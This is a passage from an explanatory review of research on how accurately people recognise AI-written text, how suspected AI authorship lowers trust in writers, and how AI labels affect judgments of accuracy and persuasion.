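Here Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. Accuracy is higher on pairs because two texts supply more evidence than one. A score of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to a d' of about 1.63, and so to about 79% on single texts. Even 79% may be too high, because the two texts in a pair often dealt with the same subject, which makes differences in style easier to see.

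Short texts give readers less evidence of who or what wrote them. One specialist who judged single tweets in Arabic dialects was right 50.1% of the time, while accuracy on pairs of Arabic news stories was between 93% and 100%. Part of that gap comes from judging texts in pairs rather than singly, and part probably comes from length. Short length also limits watermark detection.

Genre can affect accuracy more than expertise or pairing. A Vietnamese specialist scored 80.3% on news but 50.7% on Wikipedia articles, though both tests used pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because so much of it is in their training data. Kalashnikova and colleagues found structured and factual formats easier to identify than complex ones, which doesn't fully fit the Wikipedia result. In studies that Ramos reviewed, 576 readers of Hungarian stories were right 66% of the time,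 while 20 university language instructors correctly identified machine translations 28% of the time.

A reader who can spot one model's writing cannot always spot another's. The reader of Arabic tweets recognised 59% of the tweets that Qwen2 wrote in Levantine dialect, but only 15% of GPT-4o's. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one experienced reader, who relied heavily on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses, caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged no human ones. On a batch that included articles by Anthropic's Claude, which the reader had never used, they caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles.

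Another of the five readers treated informality as a sign of a human writer. They caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and none when the researchers prompted o1-pro to sound human. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other four did not share this weakness. Paraphrasing the AI articles made several automatic detectors much less accurate but had almost no effect on the group.

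The experiments by Loth and colleagues, Milička and colleagues, and Russell and colleagues all used models from 2024 or earlier. Readers may be better or worse at recognizing text from the models in use at the end of 2026, because the models have changed and readers have had two more years of practice.

Finally, all of these experiments asked people to look for AI. Ramos describes a small study in which 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a program. Those who knew that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes experiments in which people who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more likely than others to suspect that a message came from AI. An editor who would score 90% in a test may therefore still read an AI-written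 email without suspecting it.

### Confidence and feedback

Milička and colleagues also tested whether readers can judge their own skill. They gave GPT-4o the openings of several hundred Czech texts, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and had it continue each in the same style. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long, one from the machine's continuation and one from the real text. For each pair, they chose the passage they thought was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only a summary at the end.

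Without feedback, participants were right 55.4% of the time, and their accuracy fell as their confidence rose. Their most confident answers were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. With feedback, they were right 65.1% of the time, and their most confident answers were among the more accurate.

Average confidence was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, but feedback shifted people's confidence toward the judgments they got right. The improvement in calibration is less certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy in the feedback group was positive but could have been due to chance. Feedback did clearly remove the pattern in which people were more confident when they were wrong.

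Inexperienced readers were also overconfident in the study by Russell and colleagues. The four of them rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.39 of the five readers who were nearly always right, so confidence would have been a poor guide to which group to believe.

Feedback helped the Czech readers identify AI text but did not help participants in the earlier experiment on personal profiles. One likely reason is that the Czech participants compared two continuations of the same text, so each correction drew attention to differences in style rather than subject. The texts also came from one model with one prompt, so participants may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's Czech style rather than AI text in general. Nobody retested them later or with another model.

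Other results on training are modest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse authors of using AI, cites work on GPT-3 text in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Kalashnikova and colleagues found that participants improved by only 0.1 to 0.2% as they worked through the texts. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when tired readers increasingly answered "fake". If that pattern holds up, it is a reason to keep training sessions short and to avoid asking moderators or teachers to judge long runs of text by eye.

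*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) proposes a detector that points to specific evidence for each verdict, partly so that users can learn from it. This fits the Czech result, where people improved even though the feedback gave no reasons. But users would also learn any mistakes the detector makes, and the paper does not test whether readers get better.

### The cues readers rely on

Successful and unsuccessful readers look for different things. The inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to mistake many human journalists' writing for AI text. They also expected people to write more correctly than machines, while the experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. The experienced readers looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic sentences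 and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that human reporters repeat the word "says", while AI models tend to vary it with "notes" or "explains".

The specialists in the multilingual study relied more on content. Human texts had more exact figures, names, places and dates, reflected local culture and religion better, and varied more in length and structure. When Wang and colleagues described these differences to the models in the prompt, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in more than half of cases. People who want to avoid detection can therefore use the same cues that readers do.

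The Czech readers tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. But they found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so following that rule consistently would give the wrong answer most of the time. They also expected AI to sound static and formal, which helped when a text matched the stereotype and misled them when a person had written something stiff. Feedback weakened both assumptions, though the one about readability persisted to some extent.

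Outside the laboratory, the cues people use are even less consistent. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 74 high school and university students in Vermont and on 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI text, about half of them with a stated reason. More than 90% of the students felt they could recognize AI text at least sometimes, but they disagreed about how. Some looked for mistakes and others for the absence of mistakes, and some expected flowery language while others expected plain language. A few contradicted themselves, including one who described AI writing as both hedging and very direct.

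The sharpest disagreement was between students, who thought AI writing was neutral and had no opinions, and Wikipedia editors, who thought it was promotional and "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to context. People often suspect AI when a text doesn't fit its setting, and a friend's message should sound personal while an encyclopedia article should not. This explanation is persuasive, and it suggests that the cue partly reflects how well a text fits its setting. A new Wikipedia editor who writes like a press officer would raise the same suspicion as a chatbot. The researchers did not check whether any of the tags were right.

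Editors also gave shorter reasons over time. From December 2025 to September 2026, the share of reasons that cited a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, while the share that cited an outside resource rose above 80%. By the summer, most of those citations pointed to a noticeboard where editors coordinate cleaning up AI text. Three editors placed about 70% of all the tags. When the researchers left those three out, the trend still appeared, but it was later and weaker. A tag that only links to the noticeboard gives readers little evidence beyond what is already there, and ten such tags on related pages may all rest on one person's judgment.

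Liking a work also makes readers more likely to judge it human-made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made, and most then named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how they judged other pictures and how other people judged that one. This held for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. For favourites, people's bias towards answering "human" rose by 0.66 on the c scale from signal detection theory, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two kinds apart, rose by only 0.16.

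People who disliked AI art also mistook it for human work. Among participants whose favourite was an AI picture, 80% of those with the lowest opinion of AI art believed a person had made it, compared with 56% of those with the highest opinion.

Poems showed the same pattern, but accuracy was worse. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues also reanalysed, 230 people rated ten poems and then guessed who wrote each one. Every extra point on a seven-point quality scale made the answer "human" 11.5 percentage points more likely. But participants rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30) than the human poems (4.18), which were by poets including Shakespeare and Dickinson. They therefore called the AI poems human more often (61%) than the real ones (55%), and were right only 47.3% of the time.

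In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Max Read points out that people who score below chance may still have some ability to tell AI text from human text. People could partly tell the two kinds of poem apart but attached the wrong label to each. Such readers need to learn that their labels are reversed more than they need practice at noticing differences, which may be why simple feedback helped the Czech participants. Feedback would help less if liking a work and believing a person made it reinforce each other, and the reanalysis could not show whether the liking causes the belief or the belief causes the liking.

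### What a hunch is worth

Readers can use Bayes' rule with these accuracy figures to estimate how likely they are to be right when they feel that a machine wrote a text. Suppose that 10% of the texts they read are AI-made, which is a reasonable order of magnitude for some kinds of writing. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on teaching writing, cites estimates that AI wrote 10% of the abstracts published in the medical database PubMed in 2024 and over 5% of recent Wikipedia articles.

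Kalashnikova and colleagues found that readers were right 59% of the time on average. Suppose a reader with that accuracy makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of text, and 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-made. The reader correctly says "AI" about 59 of those 100, but also says it about 41% of the 900 human texts, which is 369. Only 59 of the 428 "AI" verdicts, or 14%, are correct, so an "AI" verdict raises the probability that a text is AI-made from 10% to 14%.

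The table repeats the calculation for other readers, still with 10% of texts AI-made. The two middle rows use an assumed error rate that is the same for both kinds of text, and the other two use the rates Russell and colleagues measured.

| Reader | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | "AI" verdict is right | Text called "human" is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four readers with little AI writing experience | 56.7% | 52% | 11% | 9% |
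| Average reader in *TURING* | 59% | 41% | 14% | 7% |
| Language technology specialists | 87.6% | 12.4% | 44% | 1.5% |
| Five frequent users of AI for writing | 92.7% | 4% | 72% | 0.8% |

The assumption of equal error rates matters little for the average reader. Someone who leans towards "human", catching 50% of AI texts and wrongly flagging 32% of human ones, is also right 59% of the time on a balanced test, and their "AI" verdicts would be right 15% of the time. The specialists' row is too high for everyday reading, because most of their tests used pairs of texts. At the 79% accuracy that the conversion gives for single texts, an "AI" verdict would be right about 30% of the time.

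The specialists and the five frequent users differ mainly in their false alarms. Both groups caught similar shares of the AI texts, but by these figures the frequent users wrongly flagged only a third as many human texts. Their "AI" verdicts would still be less reliable at a lower base rate, as happened with Schnell's essay detector. If only 1% of texts were AI-made, about 19% of the frequent users' "AI" verdicts would be correct, compared with about 1.4% of the average reader's.

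Their advantage also shrinks when someone tries to hide that a text is AI-written. When the researchers prompted o1-pro to make its articles sound human, the same five people individually caught 74% of them on average and wrongly flagged about 7% of human articles. If 10% of articles were AI-written, an "AI" verdict from one of these readers would be right about 53% of the time.

Asking several good readers helps a great deal. The majority vote of the five produced no false alarms on 150 human articles. With that sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%, and a majority verdict of "AI" would then be right about 85% of the time. The gain depends on readers making different mistakes. Voting won't help if all five have learned the same wrong rule, as the readers of the personal profiles had.

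For most people, a hunch about whether a text is AI-written is a reason to check where it came from, but is seldom enough to act on alone. Untrained readers in the Czech experiment did worst when they were most confident, so a strong hunch should count for no more than a weak one unless the reader has tested their judgment on texts whose origin is known.

The calculation also treats every text as either human or AI-made, although many are a mixture. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with the same AI chatbot available, and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Most of the submitted text matched the chatbot's wording almost exactly. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which one a human had written. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time.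 With only 41 pieces in the study, a few unusually natural ones could have produced that edge. The judges also didn't know that both writers had used the chatbot, and they couldn't answer "neither".

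## Suspicion when nothing is labelled

Readers' hunches about authorship can change how much they trust a writer, though most readers never learn whether they were right. In experiments without reliable labels, readers' trust depends on where they believe an item came from, and its actual origin makes little difference.

### The Replicant Effect

In three experiments, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019, *AI-Mediated Communication*) asked participants to read short profiles of Airbnb hosts and rate each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. People had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about who wrote them.

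In one experiment, 389 participants rated the same ten host profiles. Some believed the hosts had written them all. The others watched a short video of a fictitious profile generator and believed AI had written them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average rating of 66.64.

The result changed when participants believed that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts the rest. In another experiment, participants marked each profile on a scale from 1 ("definitely human-written") to 6 ("definitely AI-generated") before rating the host. Each step towards "AI" went with a drop in trust of 2.5 points for profiles that people generally found trustworthy, and of less than one point for other profiles. This is a correlation, and participants may have disliked a host first and blamed AI afterwards.

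The last experiment avoided this problem by assigning beliefs at random. A separate group had already sorted the profiles by whether they looked AI-written or human-written. Each of the 208 participants heard one of four accounts of where the profiles came from, then rated five of each kind. The table gives the average trust ratings.

| What participants believed | Human-looking profiles | AI-looking profiles |
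|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| The set was mixed, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| The set was mixed, with labels on the "AI" profiles | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| The set was mixed, and participants judged authorship first | 69.4 | 66.2 |

People who had no reason to think of AI trusted the hosts with AI-looking profiles slightly more than the others, so the profiles themselves were no worse. Once participants believed the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles, those hosts lost between 3 and 5 points relative to the human-looking ones. Jakesch and colleagues named this loss the Replicant Effect, after the androids that pass for people in *Blade Runner*. The loss was smallest when the profiles had no labels, and in the simpler of the two analyses, the loss without labels could have been due to chance.

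One possible explanation for why participants did not mind when they thought AI had written everything is that authorship reveals something about a host only if hosts differ in it. When every host uses the generator, using it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so readers learn nothing about any one host from it. In a mixed set, a reader can wonder why a particular host did not bother. Participants' comments fit this account. They rarely questioned whether the generated profiles were accurate, but some resented the hosts for using them, and one called the practice "a bit lazy". A simpler explanation, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that people who rate a uniform set have nothing to compare it with and spread their scores around the same point on the scale.

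Other researchers have since found the effect in chats, online dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). The chat result, which Dolan describes in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (2023), shows the difference between actual and suspected AI use especially clearly. People who used a tool that suggested AI replies wrote more positively and thought better of each other, but people thought worse of partners they suspected of using such replies.

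### A real photograph that nearly half its viewers took for AI

People are also suspicious of news photographs. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, an outlet that publishes journalism by academics. The article appeared with either the original press agency photograph or a closely matched image made with OpenAI's DALL·E, and with or without a line stating the image's source. Participants then chose whether to request the outlet's weekly newsletter.

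The choice of image made little difference to how many people asked for the newsletter. The share ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, and the differences could have been chance. The study was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 5.5 to 8 percentage points.

After the newsletter choice, participants had to answer yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% answered yes, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Crediting the photographer lowered the share for the real photograph only to 42.9%.

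Whether people asked for the newsletter depended on that answer. The table shows the share of people who asked for it after seeing an image with no source line.

| Image shown | Thought it was real | Thought it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Press photograph | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| AI-generated image | 41.8% | 31.4% |

Demand was about 10 points lower among people who believed the image was AI-made, whichever image they had seen. They also tended to rate the outlet lower. Among those who saw the uncredited real photograph, about 19% of people who thought it was AI-made gave the outlet one of the two lowest marks for accuracy, compared with 3% of those who thought it was real.

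Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they randomised only the image and the source line, not what participants believed. Someone who already distrusts the media may be more inclined both to call a news photograph fake and to turn down a newsletter, which would produce the same results. Participants also rated quality after the question about AI, which may itself have made some of them suspicious. The newsletter choice avoids this second problem because it came before that question.

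To separate cause from correlation, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a method that estimates a belief's effect by using a random influence on that belief. The random influence here was the source line, which made people more likely to answer "AI" when it appeared under the AI image and slightly less likely when it appeared under the photograph. People who answered "AI" because of the source line rated the outlet lower, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to be conclusive. The source line was also a weak instrument, shifting answers by only about 10 points, and it may have affected opinions in other ways. A few participants reasoned that if the picture came from AI, the article probably did too.

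The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that swapping a real photograph for an AI image had little effect on readers, but only suggestive evidence that their beliefs about the image caused the 10-point gap. It also used just one article and one pair of images.

### Most readers do not ask

Both studies raised the subject of AI with most of their participants, but in everyday reading usually nobody brings it up. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested this situation by asking 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, a nanny application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. ChatGPT wrote all four, and the researchers lightly edited them.

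Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and diligence. The researchers standardized the ratings so that 0 is the average and each unit is one standard deviation.

| What participants knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | +0.43 |
| It could be entirely Alex's or entirely AI-written | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

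People who knew nothing about the source rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had written the email. Mentioning that AI might have written the email lowered the rating, but by much less than saying that it had.

Zhu and Molnar used these numbers to estimate how suspicious the uncertain group was. If people average their impressions according to how likely they think each source is, then

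p = (U − H) / (A − H)

where p is the probability they give to AI authorship, and U, H and A are the ratings when the source is uncertain, human and AI. The result is about 19%. The same formula gives zero for the group that heard nothing about the source.

Zhu and Molnar call even the uncertain group's impressions too positive, because 45.7% of participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. This criticism seems too strong, because people who sometimes use AI for messages don't use it for all of them. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 of the previous 14 days, or 16% of days, and some of that was only editing. A sensible guess at the chance that an email was written entirely by AI may be 19%, though zero is clearly too low.

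Participants also knew that AI writing was common. They estimated that 42% of Americans had used a chatbot to write or edit a message at some point, and that 32% did so every week. But they did not apply that knowledge to Alex until somebody raised the possibility. Levine's truth-default theory predicts this result, which is harder to reconcile with the rival theory that people make an educated guess from the base rate. However, participants were only imagining the email for a survey, so they may have thought that doubting it was beside the point.

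The version of the study published in 2026 adds an experiment with 654 people, which the researchers ran seven months later. According to PsyPost, it used a wider range of messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner, and produced the same pattern. People who heard nothing about the source assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a known human writer. People who knew that AI had written the message thought that the sender had made less effort and that the words were a poorer guide to the sender's feelings, and these two judgements accounted for the whole penalty.

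Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else (see the previous section). Molnar adds in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that they penalised a sender slightly less when they knew about the AI.

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found the same default in a setting closer to ordinary reading. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two AI models rewrite each one in four ways, from light refinement to adding a new idea. Each of 214 LinkedIn users rated one original and three rewritten posts on five-point scales, without being told that AI was involved. Rewriting changed the average trust rating by 0.016 points, and the data rule out a change of more than about an eighth of a point either way. Ratings of transparency, or how clearly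 a post shows what its information is based on, did not change either.

The researchers then asked the same participants whether a human or an AI had written each post. Participants called the rewritten posts human about as often as AI (275 verdicts to 276), but called the originals human three times as often as AI. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but leaned strongly towards answering "human".

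Readers trusted posts 0.23 points more when the model was told to add a new idea than when it was only asked to refine the text. The model invented that idea, and no human author checked it. Readers who give unlabelled posts the benefit of the doubt can therefore end up trusting the least reliable part of a text.

These results are consistent with the Replicant Effect, because the penalty appears only when readers are already wondering about authorship. Joos and colleagues found a hint of this in their own sample, where participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten posts lower. The correlation was weak, and the study had not assigned these participants to be suspicious.

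### When suspicion is reasonable

Suspicion can be reasonable rather than mere prejudice, even though it often falls on human work. A reader who cares who wrote a message but cannot tell should give some weight to the chance that a machine wrote it, and more weight as AI writing becomes more common. Whether a particular reader's suspicion is reasonable depends on how likely AI authorship is, how much evidence the reader has and whether authorship matters to the judgment at hand.

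Authorship matters a great deal for an apology, because part of its value is the sender's effort. It matters less for judging whether a host keeps a clean flat. For news outlets, Adena and colleagues offer a model in which readers treat an AI-looking picture as a clue to editorial standards. If careless outlets publish such pictures more often than careful ones, readers are right to trust the outlet less, even when a particular picture turns out to be real. Their experiment involved only one outlet, so it could not test whether careless outlets do publish more of them.

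The study did show that viewers' impressions of this picture were essentially useless as evidence of its origin. People called the AI image AI-made 45.8% of the time and the real one 47.2% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.97. A reader who marked the outlet down because the picture looked AI-made had no real evidence that the outlet had used AI.

Readers of the LinkedIn posts had better evidence. Excluding "don't know" answers, they called 50% of the AI-rewritten posts AI and 25% of the originals, so an "AI" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 2. If AI had rewritten a fifth of the posts in a feed, that verdict would raise the probability that AI rewrote a given post from 20% to 33%. A reader who would penalise a known AI post should then apply about a third of the penalty.

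When the Airbnb participants judged authorship first, their trust fell to its lowest level at a score of 4 out of 6, just past the midpoint, and stayed there up to "definitely AI-generated". They treated mild suspicion like certainty, which a calibrated reader would not do.

Even perfectly calibrated suspicion penalizes human authors, because readers cannot tell their unlabelled writing from AI's. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the gap between a known human email and a known AI email was 1.33 standard deviations. If AI wrote 20% of all emails and readers discounted every unlabelled one accordingly, people who wrote their own would lose about 0.27 standard deviations. At 50%, they would lose about 0.67. At present, readers suspect nothing, so secret AI users get the full benefit of being taken for human writers, and people who admit to using AI bear the whole penalty.

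Readers may also assume different rates of AI use for different people. Zhu and Molnar's participants thought that 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used AI for messages, compared with 42% of the general public. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes another study, in which people expected others to use AI writing tools more often than they would themselves. If these beliefs are wrong, readers will suspect strangers too much and friends too little.

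### Accusations against human authors

Amazon reviews show suspicion that no researcher prompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, published in September 2026, examined 863 reviews that gave one to three stars to 78 bestsellers. An AI model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book, and 38 reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold. On closer reading, two of those made no such allegation. The sample consists of prominent critical reviews, so the 4.4% is a poor estimate of how many readers suspect AI overall.

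In the Generative AI category, 13 of 37 critical reviews (35%) alleged AI authorship, and all 13 concerned the same three titles. The rate was below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening, American history and computer security.

Some of this suspicion was reasonable. Research cited in the study suggests that more than half of new books in 2025 contained some AI text. Self-published books, which go through less editorial checking, drew more suspicion than books from established publishers. A few reviewers also gave concrete evidence, such as photographs of the wrong plants in a herbal guide whose author did not seem to exist. Facts like these, reported independently by several reviewers, are much better evidence than one reviewer's dislike of the style.

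Seven of the 36 genuine allegations gave no evidence. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was in one of the three categories about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, self-help or gardening. Books about AI may contain more AI text, which could justify some of the extra suspicion. The study's design cannot show how much of the difference comes from that and how much from readers having AI on their minds.

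Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2024, a reviewer of a 2018 book wrote that "most of this book is either AI generated", and in 2025 another wrote that a 2019 machine learning textbook read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT. The second reviewer gave the textbook one star, which lowered its rating, and other buyers could read the false accusation on its sales page.

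The study does not trace how those two reviews affected the authors. Across the whole sample, books that attracted accusations ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than books that did not, with median positions of 5.5 and 7. But the sample included only bestsellers, so any books that suspicion had driven off the lists would be missing.

The stakes are higher when the suspicious reader has power over the writer. PsyPost quotes Molnar on a growing number of lawsuits against colleges by students who failed courses or were expelled over suspected AI use. The lawsuits don't prove that the accusations were false, but a false accusation can deprive a student of a degree. Molnar thinks academics may be far more alert to AI than the public, and is now testing whether high stakes, such as grades and hiring decisions, make people suspicious.

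The Amazon data suggest that self-published authors and people who write about AI face the most suspicion. Writers in formulaic genres are probably at risk too, since all six accusations in the computer security category were about guides to certification exams, which must follow the published exam objectives. The study did not record authors' ethnicity, nationality or first language. In 2024, *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* reported that it was still unknown whether the loss of trust falls more heavily on some social groups.

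There is some reason to worry that people writing in a second language will be wrongly suspected of using AI. Automatic detectors have wrongly flagged their essays at high rates, and the readers of personal profiles described in the previous section took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI. One Amazon reviewer described a badly written security guide as "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

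## What a correct label changes

A correct AI label tells readers that AI was used, which they would otherwise have to guess. This could change where they think an item came from, how accurate they think it is, whether it persuades them, whether they share it, and how much they trust the person who disclosed the AI use. Researchers have tested all five in experiments, and the effects range from very large to none.

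### Belief about origin

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a short persuasive message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

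Of the people told nothing about who wrote the message, 31% thought AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Of those given the AI label, 94.6% believed that AI was the author. Of those falsely told that a human expert had written the message, 89.3% believed that claim.

A less prominent notice has a much smaller effect. In the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, described in the previous section, a line under the news image naming its source shifted answers about whether the image was AI-made by only about 10 percentage points. Gallegos and colleagues told participants outright who the author was, whereas a credit line under a picture is easier to miss.

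### Perceived accuracy

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed about 2,000 Americans 16 news headlines each, half of them true and half false. Humans wrote half of the headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same articles. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw a correct AI label on every ChatGPT headline. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them.

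Labelling the ChatGPT headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale, or about 4% of its range. The drop was similar for true and false headlines. Without labels, participants had rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones, so the label roughly offset the advantage from ChatGPT's wording.

Another group saw the label "False" on the false headlines, which lowered the headlines' accuracy ratings by 0.58 points, nearly three times as much as the "AI-generated" label did. Participants did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". Even without labels, they were fairly good at telling true headlines from false ones, rating the true ones 1.32 points higher.

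A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, investigated the cause of the drop. Some participants saw the AI label with no explanation, and others first read one of three definitions of it. In the mildest definition, a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style. In the middle one, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI chose the topic and wrote everything.

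An "AI-generated" label with no definition lowered ratings about as much as one with the strongest definition. Labels with the two milder definitions had no detectable effect. People who see a label with no definition therefore seem to assume that a machine did all the work. Readers have reason to find out what the AI did before marking a text down, but the label rarely includes that information.

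Both experiments used online volunteers, who may differ from the public. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) instead tested 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits by randomly sampling British addresses. Each participant read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of income, on a page that resembled the BBC News site. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

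The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, again about 4% of the range, and interest in learning more about the policy by about 3% of its scale. It did not detectably change support for basic income or concern about misinformation in online news. The result for basic income fits the view that people's opinions on welfare are too settled for one article's label to change them. The result for misinformation is some evidence against the worry that correct labels will make people distrust the news in general, although participants saw a single label once.

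Before the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news media had begun to use it. The explanation made the label less damaging, though Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. By their estimates, the accuracy penalty was roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They suggest that the explanation made AI-written news seem more normal.

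The survey ran in mid-2024, when just over half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, the penalty may be smaller now that far more people use the technology. Nobody has repeated the survey to check.

### When labels make people worse at judging content

An AI label would be most useful if it lowered belief in false items more than in true ones. That would widen discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones. The headline experiments found no widening, and two other experiments found that a label could narrow the gap.

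In an experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, which were about food safety and disease prevention. Four were correct, and four repeated rumours that a government-backed site had debunked. Some posts randomly carried a red notice at the top saying that a system had detected AI-generated content. The notice lowered ratings of the correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised ratings of the false ones.

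The researchers argue that the label made false posts seem more objective, because people think of machines as impartial, but made good explanations seem cold. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the Western countries where most label experiments were done. Alternatively, readers who saw the label may have paid less attention to the posts, which would move both high and low ratings towards the middle of the scale. The study used only four posts of each kind, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that labels help rumours.

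In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to judge the reasoning in 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same description of authorship on every comment or no description. The table shows the average ratings of the fallacious comments, where 5 is the most logical.

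| Label on the comments | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Participants rated the sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label, but they rated the flawed ones higher when the label credited a human. This cut the gap between the two ratings from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. The two groups who saw a label crediting a human also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

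People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the correct label was "written by a human with AI assistance." That label made readers far worse at spotting bad arguments than no label did. Readers were no harsher with the "written by AI" label than with no label. The labels hardly changed the ratings that three language models gave the same comments, although some models were stricter than others.

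The effect, nearly a full point on a five-point scale, is several times larger than those in the headline and basic income experiments. Participants received instructions about the source before they began and then saw the same label 32 times, which may have strengthened the effect. They also rated logic rather than factual accuracy. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the size of the effect is less certain than the general point that a reassuring label can make readers less critical.

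### Persuasion

People may rate a message as slightly less accurate and still change their minds because of it. Gallegos and colleagues asked participants how much they supported a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message about it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written were as persuasive as unlabelled ones, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points in favour of the label. The data rule out a loss of more than about 1.7 points from labelling. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not differ reliably either.

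On persuasion, this result conflicts only slightly with the accuracy penalty in the other experiments. If a label made a message 4% less persuasive, matching the loss in perceived accuracy, it would reduce the 9.74-point shift by only about 0.4 points. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 3 points.

The conflict over accuracy is harder to dismiss. One likely explanation is that the labels were worded differently, since "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is more flattering than "generated by ChatGPT". Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that the claim of expertise may have offset distrust of AI.

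The result may not hold for propaganda, such as a labelled lie on a divisive subject, because the messages were factual and the researchers chose subjects on which few people had strong views. The participants were Americans surveyed in 2024. Contrary to the overall result, messages labelled as AI-written persuaded older participants about 3 points less than messages labelled as human-written, but the researchers examined several subgroups, so this difference could be due to chance.

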